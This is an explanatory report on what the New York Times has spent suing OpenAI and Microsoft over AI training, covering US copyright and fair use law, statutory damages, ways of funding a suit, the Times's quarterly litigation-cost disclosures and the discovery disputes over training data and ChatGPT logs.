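# What the New York Times has spent suing OpenAI and Microsoft, and which publishers can afford to sue AI companies

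## What Sulzberger said, and how copyright lawsuits are paid for

The New York Times sued OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and its business partner Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had copied its articles without permission to build their AI products. On 1 June 2026 A. G. Sulzberger, the paper's publisher, told the World News Media Congress in Marseille that the lawsuit had already taken two and a half years and "cost over 20 million dollars". AFP's *New York Times publisher slams AI companies for theft from news outlets* (2026) reports that he spoke on the opening day of the congress, a gathering of news executives from more than 60 countries run by the publishers' association WAN-IFRA. In the speech, *AI, journalism and the uncertain future of the public square*, he said that lawsuits are slow and expensive, that most news organisations "lack the resources to go to court",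 and that AI companies doubtless know this.

It is not quite clear which lawsuits the $20 million covers. The Times later also sued Perplexity, an AI search company. *New York Times chief* (Tobitt, 2026), a report for the trade publication Press Gazette, took the figure to include that case. The period of two and a half years fits only the suit against OpenAI and Microsoft. But the Times's accounts have a single line for all its suits of this kind, Generative AI Litigation Costs, and if Sulzberger used that line, Tobitt's reading is right.

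The Times can afford the sum. It comes to about $8 million a year over two and a half years, or roughly 0.4% of the more than $2 billion that Sulzberger says the paper spent on its journalism in 2025. A newsroom with a total budget of $2 million would need four years' budget to pay for one year of the same litigation.

### The argument of the speech

Sulzberger argued that AI companies pay for the talent, computing power and energy that go into their models, but take the data, much of it copyrighted work, without asking. They then use it to answer questions that would once have sent a reader to a news site. Publishers lose the advertising and subscriptions that pay for reporting, he argued, and AI products eventually lose their own supply of new facts. He said traffic to the largest newspapers tracked by Comscore, a measurement firm, had fallen by more than 45% on average over four years.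 AI use grew during that period, but the figure does not separate AI's effect from that of other changes in search and social media.

Sulzberger's speech at times reflected the Times's position as a litigant. He said AI companies are violating "settled law", but the Times has asked a court to decide whether training on news articles is legal. He did not reject AI itself, and the Times uses it in its own newsroom and has licensed its work to Amazon. Hertsgaard (2026), in *Why Aren't Newsrooms Covering This AI Speech?*, noted that the company published the text as a press release and that the Times's journalists did not report on it.

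Sulzberger gave four pieces of advice to publishers who want to defend their work. First, they should assert their rights, because rights that nobody insists on will lapse in practice. He said this takes courage and sometimes money. It is the only one of the four that necessarily leads to court, which he had just told most of his listeners they could not afford. Second, they should consider licence offers carefully, checking whether the price is close to fair value and whether they keep a say in how the AI company uses their work. Third, they should press legislators to protect intellectual property, make bots identify themselves, require AI companies to disclose how they use news, and hold those companies liable for defamatory output. Fourth, they should join with one another and with other creative industries, such as music, by backing each other's court cases and working through trade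 associations.

The AI companies' main defence is fair use, the US rule that allows some copying of protected work without permission. In an October 2026 brief, summarised in PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), OpenAI argued that training on articles was transformative and that its expert had found only 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats.

### What copyright covers, and what fair use excuses

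Section 102 of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*, the federal copyright statute, protects original works of authorship once someone has fixed them in a tangible form, such as on paper or on a server. It does not protect ideas, concepts or discoveries. A newspaper therefore owns the wording of its report on a city budget but not the budget figures, and a rival may report the same figures in its own words. AI companies rely on this distinction when they say their products take only facts. Sulzberger replies that a chatbot can give out those facts only because its maker first copied the whole article, including its wording.

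Whether that copying was fair use depends on four factors, which the U.S. Copyright Office's *Fair Use Index* explains for lay readers.

- **Purpose and character of the use.** Courts are readier to excuse noncommercial copying, and also "transformative" copying, which adds something new, with a further purpose, and does not substitute for the original. OpenAI's claim about training belongs here.
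- **Nature of the work.** Copying a news item is easier to defend than copying a novel, which gives AI companies a better position against newspapers than against novelists.
- **Amount used.** Taking a whole work counts against the copier, though some courts have excused it. Training involves whole articles.
- **Effect on the market.** Courts ask whether the copying harms the present or future market for the original, and what would happen if everyone did it. The readers and revenue that Sulzberger says publishers are losing matter legally because of this factor.

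Publishers and authors have also put forward a broader theory of market harm, called market dilution, in which AI systems can produce so much competing text that demand for the originals falls, even if no single output copies any of them. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported that several outside briefs in the Times litigation attack this theory. Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case* reported that the Justice Department told the judge that training on copyrighted texts should not expose developers to broad liability. The government's brief does not bind the court, but it makes it hard to call the question settled.

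Courts decide fair use case by case, and no fixed number of words or percentage of a work is safe to copy. This raises the cost of suing, because a publisher cannot win just by showing that an AI company copied its articles. It also has to gather evidence of how the company used them and how that use affected the publisher's business, and it usually has to pay experts to interpret both.

### Registration and its deadlines

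An author owns the copyright in a work from the moment of creating it. But under section 411 of the statute, set out in the U.S. Code's *Registration and civil infringement actions* (2017), the owner of a US work generally cannot sue for infringement until the Copyright Office has registered the claim or refused it. Fourth Estate, a news organisation, had licensed articles to a website that kept them up after cancelling the licence. It sued after applying for registration but before the office had acted. In *Fourth Estate Public Benefit Corp. v. Wall-Street.com, LLC* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the dismissal of the suit. The justices acknowledged that processing, which took a week or two in 1956, now took many months, but they left it to Congress to supply the staff and money.

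A publisher can solve that problem by waiting for the registration, after which it can also sue over earlier infringement. But under Section 412, if someone begins copying a published work before its registration takes effect, the owner cannot recover statutory damages or legal fees unless it registered the work within three months of first publication. Suppose a paper publishes an investigation on 1 March and an AI company copies it the next day. If the paper registers the article in May, it can still seek every remedy. If it registers in July, it can seek only an injunction, compensation for losses it can prove and the infringer's profits from the copying. According to the congressional notes printed with the section in the U.S. Code, the grace period exists for newsworthy works, which others may copy almost as soon as they appear.

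This means a newspaper has to register its work continually. A publisher that was not doing so when AI companies collected its archive cannot fix that by registering later. Only US works must be registered before a suit, so a foreign publisher can sue in an American court without registration, but the section 412 deadline applies to both foreign and US works.

### What a winning publisher can recover

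Section 504 of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* (2024) lets a copyright owner choose between two measures of damages. One is the owner's actual loss plus any of the infringer's profits that come from the infringement. To prove those profits, the owner only has to show the infringer's gross revenue, and the infringer must then prove its expenses and any share of the profit that came from something else. Even so, it is hard to say how much of an AI company's revenue is due to one newspaper among millions of sources.

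A copyright owner can instead choose statutory damages, at any time before final judgment, without proving a loss. The court then awards between $750 and $30,000 for each work infringed. If the owner proves that the infringement was wilful, the court may award up to $150,000 per work. If the infringer proves that it did not know, and had no reason to believe, that it was infringing, the court may award as little as $200 per work. Congress last raised the main limits in 1999.

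Damages are awarded per work, so a company that copies one article a thousand times owes one award. Two companies that are jointly liable for the same infringement also owe one award between them. Awards for three separate articles total between $2,250 and $90,000, or up to $450,000 if the copying was wilful. But all the parts of a compilation count as one work, so a defendant can argue that the articles in a newspaper's daily edition are a single work.

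According to Rijo, publishers are asserting 10.8 million works in the litigation against OpenAI. At the minimum of $750 per work, damages would come to $8.1 billion. That is the most the minimum award could be, not a forecast. The court would first have to reject fair use, and OpenAI could then contest late registrations and how the publishers count their works. But the potential award explains why a company with a large, promptly registered archive might think $20 million well spent.

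### Where the money goes before a trial

Much of the expense of a US lawsuit comes from discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant evidence and answer questions under oath. In an ordinary copyright case, the evidence may include emails, contracts and sales records. In an AI case, it also includes training datasets and logs of users' conversations with the chatbot, which someone has to search. Lawyers take sworn testimony from engineers and executives in depositions, and each side's experts examine the data and criticise the other side's analysis. The publisher must also hand over its own records, because its revenue and readership are relevant to market harm.

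Disputes over discovery add to the cost of a lawsuit. In July 2026 the Times, the Daily News and other publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for withholding datasets and ChatGPT logs, according to the Associated Press report *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026). A lawyer for the Daily News accused OpenAI of misrepresenting for two years its ability to search that material for copyrighted work. OpenAI did not immediately comment. Whether or not the accusation is true, both sides had been paying lawyers to argue about what could be searched before any jury had heard the copyright claims.

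After discovery, either side can ask for summary judgment, a ruling that decides a claim or defence without a trial because no important fact is in real dispute. The judge does not weigh conflicting testimony, so if a reasonable jury could decide an important fact either way, the question goes to trial. In the Times litigation, the news publishers have moved for partial summary judgment. They have also asked the judge not to rule that training on news is fair use, according to Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*. At the start of November 2026 they were still waiting for a decision. Summary judgment can save a publisher the cost of a trial, but by then the publisher has already paid for discovery, and an appeal may follow.

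### Ways of paying for a suit

The simplest way to fund a lawsuit is to pay lawyers by the hour out of one's own funds. The client controls the case and keeps everything it recovers, but bears the whole loss if the case fails. At an assumed average of $1,000 an hour, $20 million buys 20,000 hours, or about four lawyers working full time for two and a half years, with nothing left for experts. A publisher that pays this way must be able to keep paying, because it gains very little if it runs out of money halfway through the case.

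Under a contingency fee, the lawyers take a share of what the client recovers, often about a third, and get nothing if the client loses. The law firm bears the risk, so it will want to know what the case is worth before it agrees. Without a finding of wilful infringement, a small newsroom with 100 articles registered in time could win statutory damages of $75,000 to $3 million, and a one-third fee could not exceed $1 million. Supap Kirtsaeng, who resold foreign editions of textbooks in the United States and fought a publisher's copyright claim as far as the Supreme Court, had a defence bill of about $2 million, according to JD Supra, a legal publishing site. A firm would probably not take the newsroom's case unless it thought it could prove wilfulness, which would raise the maximum award to $15 million and the fee to $5 million. If the newsroom had registered nothing in time, there would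 be no statutory damages to share.

In litigation funding, an outside investor pays some or all of the costs of a lawsuit in return for part of any recovery. If the case fails, the client usually owes the investor nothing. Because the investor and the lawyers both have to be paid, the likely award must be large enough to cover them and still leave the publisher something. Funding can help a publisher that is short of cash pursue a strong claim, but it does little if the claim is small.

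Publishers can also share legal costs by hiring the same lawyers, as the Daily News and seven sister papers have done. Courts can reduce duplication further by bringing separate lawsuits on the same subject before one judge with shared evidence, so that one deposition of an OpenAI engineer can serve a dozen plaintiffs. Each publisher must still prove that it owns its works and registered them, and it gives up some control over timing and tactics.

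In a class action, a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. The lawyers usually work on contingency, and the judge must approve both any settlement and the fee they take from it. The arrangement suits large groups of people whose claims are too small to bring alone. But the judge must first certify the class, which for a damages claim means finding that the questions its members share outweigh the ones that differ between them. A defendant in an AI case can object that market harm differs between a national daily and a weekly that barely has a website. And because statutory damages depend on registration, lawyers have a strong reason to exclude publishers that didn't register their work in time.

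### Who pays the winner's lawyers

In the United States each side normally pays its own lawyers, win or lose. In copyright cases, however, section 505 of the Copyright Act allows but does not require a court to order the losing side to pay the winner a reasonable attorney's fee, whether the winner is the publisher or the AI company. After Kirtsaeng won a copyright case brought against him by the publisher John Wiley & Sons in 2013, he asked it for more than $2 million in fees. In *Kirtsaeng v. John Wiley & Sons, Inc.* (2016), the U.S. Supreme Court told lower courts to give substantial weight to whether the losing side's position had been objectively reasonable, alongside the other circumstances of the case. An AI company that loses on fair use after the Justice Department has supported its defence will have a good argument that its position was reasonable, so a publisher would be unwise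 to budget on getting its fees back, even if it registered on time.

England and Canada usually follow the loser-pays rule, under which the loser covers much of the winner's legal costs as well as its own. This gives a publisher more to gain by suing, but also more to lose. Suppose a publisher spends $5 million on a claim worth $8 million, and a loser-pays court makes the loser cover 60% of the winner's costs. The last column gives the chance of winning the publisher would need to break even on average.

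| Rule | Result if the publisher wins | Result if it loses | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each side pays its own costs | $3 million gain | $5 million loss | 63% |
| Loser pays; the AI company also spends $5 million | $6 million gain | $8 million loss | 57% |
| Loser pays; the AI company spends $20 million | $6 million gain | $17 million loss | 74% |

When the two sides spend equally, the loser-pays rule makes a good claim somewhat more attractive, provided the publisher could survive the larger loss. When the AI company spends four times as much, the publisher has to be far more confident of winning, and its possible loss depends on how much its opponent decides to spend. Courts reduce costs they consider unreasonable, and publishers can buy insurance against having to pay the other side's costs. Before filing a claim, a small publisher would still have to consider how much a rich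 defendant might spend.

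## What the Times has spent, quarter by quarter

Since the first quarter of 2024, the New York Times Company's quarterly results have listed Generative AI Litigation Costs on a separate line, so anyone can check Sulzberger's figure. The company reported $10.8 million in 2024, $13.3 million in 2025 and $12.6 million in the first nine months of 2026, or about $36.7 million in all. It had recorded about $28.3 million of that by 31 March 2026, two months before the speech.

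The annual totals appear in The New York Times Company's *Form 8-K* (2026), filed in February. Listed companies use this form to report important news to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. The amounts for the second and third quarters of 2024 and 2025 come from the company's *Form 8-K* (2025) filings of August and November. The amount for the first quarter of 2024 is that year's total minus the other three quarters. The New York Times Company (2026) reported $4.2 million for the first quarter of 2026 in its release of 6 May.

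The last two amounts come from the trade press. The amount for the second quarter of 2026 is from PPC Land's *New York Times digital ad revenue gains 20.7% to $114 million* (2026). The third-quarter amount is from *ニューヨーク・タイムズ、デジタル購読者42万人純増で総購読者1376万人に 営業利益16.4%増* (久遠, 2026), a report for the Japanese site Media Innovation. The Media Innovation report's figures for new subscribers and digital subscription revenue match those in *New York Times Faces AI Questions as Digital Subscriber Growth Shines* (Katz, 2026), which is some reason to trust the report's litigation figure too.

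| Quarter | Cost before tax ($ million) | Running total ($ million) | Cost as a share of operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.1% |
| Q2 2024 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.5% |
| Q3 2024 | 4.6 | 7.6 | 6.0% |
| Q4 2024 | 3.2 | 10.8 | 2.2% |
| Q1 2025 | 4.4 | 15.2 | 7.5% |
| Q2 2025 | 3.5 | 18.7 | 3.3% |
| Q3 2025 | 2.4 | 21.1 | 2.3% |
| Q4 2025 | 3.0 | 24.1 | 1.9% |
| Q1 2026 | 4.2 | 28.3 | 4.6% |
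| Q2 2026 | 4.6 | 32.9 | 3.9% |
| Q3 2026 | 3.8 | 36.7 | 3.1% |

Spending has risen from year to year, though not steadily. It averaged $2.7 million a quarter in 2024, $3.3 million in 2025 and $4.2 million in the first nine months of 2026. The Times spent $12.6 million in those nine months, 22% more than the $10.3 million it spent in the same period of 2025. PPC Land also concluded that the costs were rising rather than tapering off, but it compared only the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, and spending fell slightly between the first quarters of those years. If the Times spends at least $3.3 million in the last quarter of 2026, the running total will reach $40 million by the end of the year.

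Sulzberger's "over 20 million dollars" was therefore true but well below the total. The Times passed $20 million in the third quarter of 2025. If it spent evenly through the spring of 2026, it had spent about $31 million by the day he spoke. His figure also implies about $8 million a year, less than the $13.3 million the Times spent in 2025.

### Which lawsuits are in the total

The company has changed its description of the line. In August and November 2025 it attributed the costs to "a lawsuit against Microsoft Corporation and Open AI Inc." In February 2026 it began attributing them to "certain lawsuits", which it did not name. The Times had sued Perplexity in December 2025, so the line very probably now includes that case. Because the amounts already reported did not change with the wording, the $21.1 million recorded by 30 September 2025 was spent on the OpenAI and Microsoft suit alone.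 The $15.6 million recorded since then covers that suit and at least one other.

In the speech, Sulzberger named OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity and then spoke of "ours", which leaves unclear whether he was including the Perplexity case. His statement is true either way, because the older suit, against OpenAI and Microsoft, had cost more than $20 million by itself eight months before he spoke.

The company does not publish what it spends on each suit, but the table allows a rough guess. The reported cost averaged $3.0 million a quarter while it covered one lawsuit and has averaged $3.9 million since. If the OpenAI and Microsoft suit kept costing $3.0 million a quarter, it had cost about $33 million by September 2026, and the other litigation about $3.5 million. But the older suit may have become more expensive over that time, in which case less of the increase is due to Perplexity.

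None of this explains why Sulzberger chose such a low number, but he may have rounded down or used a total from the previous autumn. If he meant only the OpenAI and Microsoft suit, the correct figure at the end of March was between $21.1 million and $28.3 million, and "over 20" fairly describes the lower end of that range.

He may instead have used an after-tax figure. Legal costs reduce a company's taxable profit, and the company puts the after-tax cost at $8.0 million for 2024, $9.8 million for 2025 and $3.1 million for the first quarter of 2026. The total, $20.9 million, closely fits his words. But people rarely quote legal bills after tax, and the match could be a coincidence. The gap remains unexplained, and it is odd because the larger number would have better supported his argument to publishers that most of them could not afford to sue.

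### What the line may leave out

The company describes this line only as "litigation-related costs". The largest part is presumably fees to outside law firms, and much of the rest is probably spent on experts and handling evidence. Companies generally record such costs in the quarter when the work is done, so the table should roughly show how much work the lawyers did each quarter.

It is not clear whether the line includes the time of the Times's own staff. In-house lawyers work on the case, engineers have to retrieve records, and editors and executives may have to testify. Because the company would pay these people anyway, it may leave their salaries in its ordinary costs. If so, the litigation uses more of the company's resources than the table shows. A large company can absorb this work fairly easily, but it is harder for a newsroom of ten to spare an editor for a month to answer the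 other side's requests for documents.

The line also leaves out anything the Times spent on the case in 2023, which is included in that year's general expenses. The Times filed its complaint in December 2023, and its lawyers must have done a good deal of work before then, but the company didn't report the costs separately until the following quarter. The $36.7 million is therefore best read as a minimum for the total cost of the litigation so far.

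### Why the company calls it a special item

The Times publishes two main measures of its operating performance. Operating profit, which follows standard accounting rules, is revenue minus all the costs of running the business, before interest and tax. Adjusted operating profit, the company's own measure, adds back depreciation and amortisation (the gradual writing-off of assets), severance pay, some pension costs and "special items", which are costs that management considers outside the ordinary course of business.

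Management has treated Generative AI Litigation Costs as a special item since it first reported them. It reasons that they come from "discrete, complex and unusual proceedings" and do not reflect how the business is performing. The costs of other lawsuits stay in the ordinary accounts and reduce both measures of profit.

In 2025 the company's operating profit was $431.6 million and its adjusted operating profit was $550.1 million. Depreciation and amortisation account for $85.0 million of the difference and the AI litigation for $13.3 million. Excluding the litigation made the company look slightly more profitable. If management had counted it as an ordinary cost, adjusted profit would have been $536.8 million, and the adjusted margin (adjusted profit as a share of revenue) would have been 19.0% instead of 19.5%. Growth in adjusted profit would hardly have changed, at 20.7% instead of 20.8%,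 because the company had excluded a similar cost the year before.

An investor could still object to leaving the litigation cost out of adjusted profit. The company treats the cost as unusual but has now reported it for eleven quarters in a row. The company is also somewhat inconsistent, because it counts licensing income from AI companies, including Amazon, towards adjusted profit but excludes the cost of suing those that did not buy a licence. If the lawsuits are part of the reason AI companies pay for journalism at all, adjusted profit should treat the two the same way. In management's defence, the lawsuits will end one day, and a legal bill tells an investor little about whether subscriptions and advertising are growing. The company also publishes profit with and without the adjustments and itemises the litigation cost, so a reader who disagrees can deduct it from adjusted profit.

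The Times excludes AI litigation from the adjusted operating costs it forecasts for investors each quarter, so it can spend more on the lawsuit without missing its forecast. According to PPC Land, the company forecast that these adjusted costs would grow by 8 to 9% in the second quarter of 2026, and reported growth of 10.0%. Will Bardeen, the chief financial officer, attributed the excess mainly to performance-related pay. AI litigation costs rose by almost a third from the same quarter of 2025, but that increase did not count towards the 10.0%.

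### How much this is for the Times

The table below compares the litigation cost in 2025 with the company's finances that year. Free cash flow is the cash the business generates after paying for equipment and other long-term investments. Net income is the profit left after tax, so the table compares it with the after-tax litigation cost of $9.8 million.

| Measure | Amount in 2025 ($ million) | Litigation cost as a share |
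|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 2,824.9 | 0.5% |
| Operating profit | 431.6 | 3.1% |
| Free cash flow | 550.5 | 2.4% |
| Net income | 344.0 | 2.8% |

The $13.3 million the Times spent on the litigation in 2025 is less than two days of its revenue. An average digital subscriber paid about $126 that year, so the litigation cost as much as about 105,000 subscribers paid. The company had 12.2 million digital subscribers at the end of the year, about 1.4 million more than at the start.

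The litigation cost is a larger share of operating profit in some quarters than in others, because the company earns far more in the last three months of the year than in the first three. In the first quarter of 2025, when the legal bill was high and earnings were at their usual seasonal low, the cost equaled 7.5% of operating profit. The company still made a profit of $58.6 million after paying it.

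Tax savings reduced the lawsuit's cost to the Times in 2025 by about $3.5 million. A publisher that makes a loss has no tax bill to reduce that year, though it may be able to use the loss later, and a nonprofit newsroom generally pays no income tax. An identical lawsuit would in effect cost them about a third more than it costs the Times.

Sulzberger put the cost of the Times's journalism in 2025 at $2 billion, which Tobitt reports covered nearly half a million articles, photographs, videos and podcasts. The paper spent about 0.7% of that amount on AI litigation that year, roughly the cost of two and a half days of journalism.

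The $2 billion figure overstates what the journalism costs, however. The company's total operating costs in 2025 were $2.39 billion. It records journalism under "cost of revenue", which was $1.39 billion and also includes the cost of serving subscribers and advertisers. Sulzberger must have counted other spending as well, perhaps on technology, marketing or management. The litigation comes to about 1% of cost of revenue. That is still small, but the legal bill is larger relative to spending on reporting than the $2 billion figure would imply.

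Between April 2025 and June 2026, the company spent $198 million buying back its own shares, about eleven times the $17.7 million it spent on AI litigation. Its buybacks in the last quarter of 2025 alone, at $55.4 million, exceeded all the litigation costs it has recorded since 2024. It has been able to fund the lawsuits while continuing to return cash to shareholders, including about $160 million through buybacks and dividends in the first half of 2026.

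Some of the company's minor sources of income would alone cover the lawsuits. In early 2025 it completed the sale of about four acres of spare land next to its printing plant in Queens. The sale brought in about $33 million, almost exactly what the company had recorded for AI litigation by June 2026. Interest and similar income came to $38.3 million in 2025, nearly three times that year's litigation cost.

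At the end of June 2026 the company had $1.22 billion in cash and securities it could readily sell, and no debt. It can pay its lawyers about $4 million a quarter out of income for as long as the case lasts, so OpenAI and Microsoft are unlikely to get a cheap settlement by dragging it out.

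## The Times against OpenAI and Microsoft: what the money has paid for

Nearly three years after the Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft, no jury has heard the case. The money has paid for writing and rewriting the complaint, defending it against motions to dismiss, about two years of discovery, and summary judgment motions that Judge Sidney Stein has yet to decide. Discovery caused the most disputes, and each side blames the other for what it cost.

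### The complaint and the first ruling

The Times filed its complaint on 27 December 2023 in the federal court in Manhattan. Bergen (2023) reported for Bloomberg that the paper accused the two companies of using millions of its articles to train chatbots and of causing billions of dollars in damages, though it demanded no specific sum. The Times attached examples of OpenAI's models reproducing its articles, a behavior both sides call "regurgitation". OpenAI maintains in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, a running commentary on its website, that the two sides had been negotiating in good faith and that it learned of the suit by reading the Times. It also accuses the paper of manipulating prompts to make the model produce the copied passages.

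The case now involves copying at three points, and a court could excuse one and not another. OpenAI copied articles to train its models. The models may reproduce parts of those articles from what they learned in training. ChatGPT can also look up an article on the web while it answers a question and draw on the text in its reply. Engineers call this last method retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, and OpenAI calls its version Browse.

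In February 2024 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss several claims. A judge deciding such a request assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether the alleged conduct would break the law. On 4 April 2025 Judge Stein dismissed some claims and left the central question of fair use for later. He found that the Times had not properly alleged that OpenAI removed copyright information, such as bylines and copyright notices, from its articles (Southern District of New York, 2025). The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits that separately from copying. The Daily News group and the Center for Investigative Reporting had made the same claim against OpenAI in enough detail for it to continue.

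By then the federal courts had begun to consolidate lawsuits against OpenAI before Judge Stein. These include the Times's suit, four other news cases and suits by book authors. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang handles discovery, and a party that disagrees with one of her orders can take its objection to Judge Stein.

In June 2026 the Times revised its complaint again, putting more weight on what OpenAI and Microsoft had copied themselves. World IP Review's *New York Times reframes OpenAI suit, sharpens focus on Microsoft* (2026) linked the change to a Supreme Court decision in March on internet providers, which made it harder to hold a company liable for infringement by its customers. That ruling came two years after the Times sued and created new work for the paper's lawyers. The New York Times' *Third Amended Complaint* (2026) still seeks "billions of dollars in statutory and actual damages".

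### Searching the training data

The Times sent OpenAI its first requests for evidence on 23 February 2024, including one for a list of every item in the training datasets. OpenAI offered to let the publishers inspect the data. At a hearing that September, its lawyers told Judge Wang that the company had no tools to search the datasets efficiently and that a search would take either side a very long time.

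OpenAI proposed that the publishers' lawyers and experts examine the data on laptops in a single room in San Francisco, which the lawyers called a sandbox. Neither the Times's law firm nor the Daily News's had an office in the city. Judge Wang asked why it would be more efficient for the publishers to search the data than for OpenAI to do it, but she accepted the company's account and ordered the arrangement.

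The publishers in the five news cases file joint briefs as the "News Plaintiffs". In a July 2026 motion, News Plaintiffs (2026) described repeated cross-country trips by lawyers and experts, days spent in the room, and nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. OpenAI declined to install some of the software the publishers had sent in advance and shut down searches already running. In November 2024, the publishers told the court that OpenAI engineers had erased their programs and search results from one of the machines.

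But OpenAI says the Times had asked for a change to the machine's setup, and that this change wiped the folders on a temporary drive that the paper was wrongly using to store its searches. According to OpenAI, no actual data disappeared and the Times only had to run the searches again. Even by that account, the publishers had to repeat work they had already paid for. They then spent another three months negotiating over searches that OpenAI would run for them. OpenAI also accuses the Times of secretly deleting records of how much its staff used OpenAI's models.

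### Twenty million conversations

Besides the training data, which can show what OpenAI copied, the publishers wanted the logs of real conversations, because only those can show how often ChatGPT gives users text from news articles. They asked OpenAI in January 2024 to preserve the logs, and a year later they asked the court to order the company to do so. On 13 May 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data" that it would otherwise delete.

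OpenAI fought the order in court and in public. The order covered chats deleted by users who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. In a brief filed ten days after the order, OpenAI (2025) opened by quoting the Times's editorial board, which had written that people "shouldn't have to sacrifice their privacy" to use digital tools. OpenAI says it later won back users' control over their chats.

The publishers accuse OpenAI of destroying evidence both before and after the order. They say OpenAI compressed tens of billions of conversations on at least 24 occasions, which made them unsearchable, and deleted billions more. Users had asked OpenAI to delete or not to save many of the deleted conversations. OpenAI could therefore say it was keeping a promise to its customers, but a company facing a lawsuit must also stop routinely deleting relevant records. At a hearing in February 2026, Judge Wang said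 there was still "an ongoing issue" about whether OpenAI had complied with her order, "given how explicit it was".

The two sides also disagree about how many conversations the publishers first requested. OpenAI says the Times initially demanded 1.4 billion, in May 2025. The publishers say they originally asked for a sample of 120 million, covering two years from December 2022. OpenAI objected that the technical burden would grow with every record and offered 20 million, which the publishers accepted as a first step. OpenAI then removed the users' identifying details but declined to hand over the whole sample.

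Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million chat logs. The company asked her to reconsider, arguing that the publishers had conceded that 99.99% of the chats were irrelevant. The publishers called that "simply false" in a November 2025 letter (News Plaintiffs, 2025) and cited OpenAI's own research, which suggested that 14 to 24% of ChatGPT users look for information about people, current events, products and recipes. Judge Wang refused to reconsider. She wrote that OpenAI had either changed its mind or never meant to produce the logs, and that neither boded well for the company.

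On 5 January 2026 Judge Stein upheld her order. OpenAI had relied on a case about wiretaps, but he found that ChatGPT users had a weaker privacy interest because they had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily and the company keeps them in the normal course of business. He added that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome form of discovery.

OpenAI had meanwhile delivered the sample in December, after an AI tool made more than 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per conversation. Judge Wang called the number mind-boggling and the data unusable. A version with fewer redactions followed on 22 January, near the end of the period for gathering facts.

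Even that version differed somewhat from the sample the publishers had chosen. OpenAI had replaced more than a million of the selected conversations because it had deleted them, and another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. The publishers say the changes left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had looked up live web pages. In their motion, they put the total replaced at over two million, or 10%, which seems high given the two separate figures.

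### Depositions and the request for sanctions

A company questioned under oath must choose a witness to speak for it and prepare that person to answer. OpenAI chose Vincent Monaco, who had already signed five sworn statements about what its systems could do. The publishers questioned him on 27 and 28 January 2026. The court later found that the pattern of objections by OpenAI's lawyers had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the examination, and ordered him to testify again.

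The sanctions motion is based on the second deposition, on 8 April. The publishers say Monaco admitted then that OpenAI had long been able to do what it had told the court it could not. In May 2025 Monaco had sworn that OpenAI had no mechanism for searching a large set of logs for specific content. They say OpenAI had built tools under an internal programme called Project Giraffe to search its training data for the publishers' articles and to test how often its models reproduced copyrighted text, and that by June 2023, six months before the Times sued, it also had a set of 78 million conversations from which it had removed personal details.

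Much of the testimony is redacted in the public version of the motion, so outsiders cannot check how far it supports the accusation. OpenAI had told the court that Project Giraffe was meant to answer a different but closely related question to the publishers', and that the 78 million conversations were neither complete nor representative. It later said the publishers had been able to inspect the conversations since April 2025. If so, the two sides had spent months litigating over data that was already available in the sandbox.

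The court's decisions give the best indication of who was in the right on each dispute.

| Dispute | What the court did |
|---|---|
| How the publishers could search the training data | Adopted OpenAI's proposal of a supervised room |
| Whether OpenAI could go on deleting chats | Ordered it to keep them |
| Whether OpenAI had to produce all 20 million sampled chats | Ordered it to, and upheld the order on appeal to Judge Stein |
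| The 19 billion redactions | Called the data unusable |
| Monaco's first deposition | Ordered a second one |
| The 78 million chats | Ordered OpenAI to produce them |
| Internal tests that OpenAI ran after the lawsuits began | Denied the publishers' request, but left them free to renew it |

OpenAI lost more of these disputes than it won, and judges criticized it, sometimes harshly. But the publishers' motion is the source for most of the judges' remarks, and the publishers' lawyers naturally picked the ones that helped them. The publishers also made very large requests. A request can be expensive to carry out even when a judge finds it proper and the other side's resistance unjustified.

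The News Plaintiffs counted at least fourteen motions, eleven hearings and six court-ordered settlement conferences in the disputes that led to the sanctions request. Lawyers usually number the pages they produce consecutively, and one OpenAI document has page numbers just below 4.9 million, which suggests that the company has produced roughly five million pages. By late October 2026 the shared docket, which also covers the authors' suits, had more than 2,100 entries. The Times's quarterly litigation costs rose above $4 million in the first half of 2026, when the disputes over the logs, the depositions and the experts' work overlapped.

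The publishers want Judge Wang to make OpenAI cover their lawyers' and experts' fees for obtaining the withheld evidence. They also want her to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations, to treat it as established that ChatGPT's logs contain "substantial and systematic" use of their work, and to tell the jury so. Those penalties could matter more to them than the money, because OpenAI's best statistic comes from that sample. The company was still using it in September, and no ruling on the motion had been reported by early December 2026.

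### What the unsealed records contain

Discovery also gave the publishers evidence they could not have obtained otherwise. In September 2026 the court unsealed internal messages and testimony. *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) reported that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had written that publishers face an "existential threat" from OpenAI's products. He called those products "largely substitutive, period" and expected them to become more so as they improved. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the company's models as "particularly good at predicting text of news articles". A Microsoft executive wrote of a "doom loop" that would damage both the company's models and the web.

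These messages bear on the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market for the original. OpenAI argues that its products do not replace news articles, but Turley seems to have thought they did. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that chatbots directly give people information they would once have gone to the source for.

Microsoft's own data support the same conclusion. When the Times's and the Daily News's websites appeared in answers from Copilot, its chatbot, people clicked through to them 83 to 93% less often than when they appeared in results from Bing, its search engine. Not all of the difference is lost readership, since people may ask a chatbot questions that they would never have taken to a news site. But the data are especially useful to a publisher arguing that chatbots replace its pages, because they come from the company that runs both products.

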